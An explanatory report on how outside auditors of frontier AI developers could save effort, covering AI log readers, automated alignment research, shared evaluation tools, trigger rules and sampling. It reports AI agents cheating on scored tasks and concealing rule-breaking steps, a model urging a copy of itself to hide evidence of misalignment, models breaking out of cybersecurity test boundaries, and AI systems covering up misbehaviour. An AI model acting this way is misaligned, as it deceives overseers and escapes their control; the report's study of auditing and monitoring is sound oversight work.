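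The records may also be incomplete. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most critical security systems. An auditor would have to spend staff time checking that the logs were intact before giving them to an AI reader.

### Automated researchers

AI agents can also do some of the research behind an evaluation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received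 a score from a separate program, and tried again.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

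The agents were also cheaper than the researchers, costing about $4 an hour each in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of training hardware.

The most useful part for auditors may be how Chen and colleagues supervised the agents. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before training began. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the description. Comparing what someone promised in writing with what they did is also the core of a compliance audit. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they detected cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had concealed a step that broke the rules.

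An auditor could use similar monitors to check a developer's logs against its safety framework. They should work well for exact promises, such as running a certain test before release. They would help much less with a promise to reduce a risk until it is "sufficiently minimized", because deciding whether the developer has done so takes judgement.

Models have so far been poor at judging safety research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so that score is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, they scored near chance or below it.

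The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose problems where a benchmark could show whether a fix worked, while the proposals in TASTE had no such benchmark. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey needed the sort of judgement that TASTE measures, since no benchmark could have shown that the survey was weak evidence.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both humans and AI agents miss, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its model is safe. An audit with such an error could be worse than no audit. Automation therefore saves time mainly for the people who run tests and read logs. The senior staff who decide what the results mean save little time and may have more to check.

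### Auditing a developer with its own model

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which the same model had taken part. Chen and colleagues likewise used Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor agents running on the same model. A model checking a copy of itself may overlook what the copy overlooks, because both had the same training. If the model has goals of its own, it might also protect the copy. METR has some evidence for this second worry, because the incidents that OpenAI shared with it about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

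The developer usually also runs the model on its own servers, so it could read the auditor's questions and learn which problems the auditor suspects. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company has offered testers "zero-data retention where needed". That reduces the risk, though auditors have to trust the company not to keep their data.

Using a competitor's model would avoid most of these problems, but Anthropic is unlikely to let an auditor send its internal logs to OpenAI. The auditor could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the developer's premises. That model may be less capable, and the auditor would need computers powerful enough to handle millions of tokens.

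A precaution that takes less work is to plant known violations. If an auditor hides 50 doctored transcripts among the real ones and the AI reader finds 45, the auditor can estimate that the reader misses about one in ten violations of that kind. The result is weak evidence about violations the auditor didn't think of, so someone should still read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. The test will also overstate how well the AI reader detects real violations if it recognises the planted transcripts as fake.

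### Shared software

Apollo and METR each used to maintain their own software for running tests, but both have moved to *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. Inspect supplies the parts that most tests need, such as sets of tasks, agents, tools for the agents to use, and programs that score the results. It also includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

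Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that a common framework makes tasks easier to share, because every evaluator uses the same format, and lets one group's improvements help all the others. Apollo also expected that everyone would spend more time on research and less on infrastructure.

METR built *Hawk* on top of Inspect to run Inspect evaluations in the cloud on a large scale. An evaluator lists the tasks, agents and models in a file, and Hawk starts each run in an isolated environment, manages the access keys, stores the results in a database and displays them on a web page. It can also scan finished transcripts automatically. METR has released Hawk for others to use and reported in mid-2026 that at least one government unit was using it.

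These tools shorten the set-up and the repeated restarts that take up much of a ten-day evaluation. A new evaluator benefits most, since it would otherwise have to write similar software before testing its first model. But changing tools also takes work. When METR moved from its old framework, Vivaria, to Inspect, it retested models so that the scores would remain comparable.

Having 200 ready-made tests helps less with frontier audits than it might seem, because a model may have seen public tasks, or their answers, during training. For this reason, OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. Evaluators can share software with everyone, but they have to keep their best tests among a few trusted groups, and those tests cost more to build than the software.

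Evaluators also have to keep the models contained. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had exceeded the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. It attributed this to the testers' configurations and controls combined with the models' growing abilities. Good shared software should make such mistakes rarer, but a flaw in it could affect every organisation that uses it.

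### Checklists and standard reports

An evaluator can build on another group's test only if the report explains how that group ran it. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that each report state whether the test measured a model's best performance, the strength of its safeguards, or how it compares with other models. The report should also describe the software around the model, how much computing power the testers used, and how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance.

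The computing budget shows why such details matter. In the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A report that omits the budget could make an inadequately tested model look safe, and the next auditor would have to repeat the tests to check.

The playbook has two limits. It leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is Apollo's speciality, and it comes from a company that the evaluators are supposed to check. OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That makes sense because many customers use the models that way, but evaluators shouldn't let a developer set all the rules for its own tests.

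Governments are also working on this. In July 2026, an international network of government institutes published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide to best practice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, proposes reporting principles for developers, government agencies and independent evaluators, partly so that readers can compare their results.

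METR's "assurance checklist" saves time by having the developer answer standard questions in writing. METR introduced it with GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to the questionnaire from METR's four-company pilot. Updating old answers is presumably quicker than writing new ones, and the evaluator can concentrate on what has changed. METR still has to check whether the answers are true. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic corrected an answer about its training only after METR asked for details.

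Apollo Research proposes standardising what evaluators check, and its four claims about subversion could serve as a fixed list. A developer's second audit could then start from the evidence gathered in the first. Apollo calls its principles for embedded evaluation a "minimal starting point". They cover only the risk of losing control of scheming models, so an auditor would need other lists for biology or cybersecurity.

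Negotiating access also takes time, and a common vocabulary would help. The European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way to describe the types and levels of access evaluators get. A law or contract could then name a level, so the two sides wouldn't have to define access from scratch each time.

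### Full audits only after large jumps

Under a *trigger rule*, auditors run a full audit only when something important has changed. The UK AI Security Institute has used several triggers to decide when to test: a model that exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks; a significant change to a released system, such as new tools; and an outside discovery, such as a new way around the safeguards.

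If six developers each released six major models a year, a regulator that wanted a full audit of every release would need 36 audits a year. Under a trigger rule, an evaluator could do a full audit only when the time horizon of a developer's best model has doubled since that developer's last full audit, and give the other releases a short check.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025. About seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours by METR's usual method. At that pace, each developer would trigger about two audits a year, for a total of 12, and the rule would save 24 full audits.

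The table uses the earlier figures of nine person-months for a full audit, 1.5 for a short check, and nine productive months per evaluator. It leaves out incidents and test renewal, which would take about six more evaluators in every case.

| Rule for six developers | Full audits | Short checks | Person-months | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of every release | 36 | 0 | 324 | 36 |
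| Full audit after each doubling, short check of other releases | 12 | 24 | 144 | 16 |
| Yearly full audit, short check of every release | 6 | 36 | 108 | 12 |
| Yearly full audit, short check after each doubling | 6 | 12 | 72 | 8 |

The trigger rule needs 20 fewer evaluators than auditing every release. But it requires twice as many full audits as the yearly schedule in Illinois, so a legislature that adopted it instead would add to the work. An organisation short of staff would do better to use a trigger to choose which releases get a short check, which saves four evaluators.

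OpenAI's recent models show what the rule could miss. GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 1.9 times as long as GPT-5.4's horizon of about 6 hours. If an evaluator's last audit of OpenAI had covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen just short of triggering another. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's tests and took part in the Hugging Face attack the following month. The rule would have required an audit if METR had discarded the runs with cheating, so the decision would have depended on how METR scored those runs.

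A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes for tasks completed half the time, but at an 80% success rate its time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR's tests also become unreliable above 16 hours, so METR couldn't use them to confirm the next doubling, from 11.3 to 22.6 hours.

A rule tied to releases would also not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A rule tied to capability wouldn't cover cases where a company switches off a safeguard, as Anthropic did with its biological weapons filters for some contractors.

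The developer shouldn't decide whether the trigger for an outside audit has been met. If that trigger had been Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, the company's own assessment would have postponed the audit, even though METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. This would catch much of what triggered audits miss, but it requires a nearly permanent team at each developer. A yearly audit, with extra checks after large jumps or serious incidents, is more realistic with the present staff.

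### Random samples of commitments

An auditor can also save time within an audit by checking only some of a framework's commitments. Suppose a framework contains 60 commitments and the auditor picks 12 at random. If the company has broken six of the 60, the sample has about a 75% chance of including at least one of those six. If it has broken only one, the chance is 20%. With a new random sample of 12 every quarter, that 20% rises to 59% over a year, provided the breach lasts all year.

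If checking commitments takes half of a nine-person-month audit, checking only one in five of them would save at most 3.6 person-months. The auditor would still need access, background knowledge of the company and time to write the report. Some commitments are too important to check only occasionally. It would be sensible to check the safeguards against biological weapons in every audit and sample the rest, without telling the company in advance which ones will be checked.

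Sampling alone probably wouldn't be enough in Illinois, where the auditor has to explain each deviation from the framework.

### Dividing the subjects among specialists

If several evaluators test the same developer's models, none of them needs expertise in every risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside tests in areas including long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. METR measured the model's time horizon, and SecureBio supplied a test of the model's ability to help with virology. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want every developer to work this way.

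Each specialist can use its tests on every developer, which spreads the cost of building them. But each developer has to vet more outsiders and answer more questions, and problems that involve two subjects may get no attention. For example, a model that hides its ability in biology concerns both SecureBio and Apollo.

Specialists can sometimes review the developer's experiments rather than repeat them. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained copies of them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to do the same, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, including METR. It changed the final training process in response to their comments. The assessors avoided an expensive experiment, but they had to rely on OpenAI to run it honestly.

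Illinois requires an auditor to report on compliance with the framework as a whole, so a developer that hired four specialists would still need one firm to combine their findings and take responsibility for the result. An accounting firm could do this if it had enough technical staff to notice when two specialists' conclusions were inconsistent.
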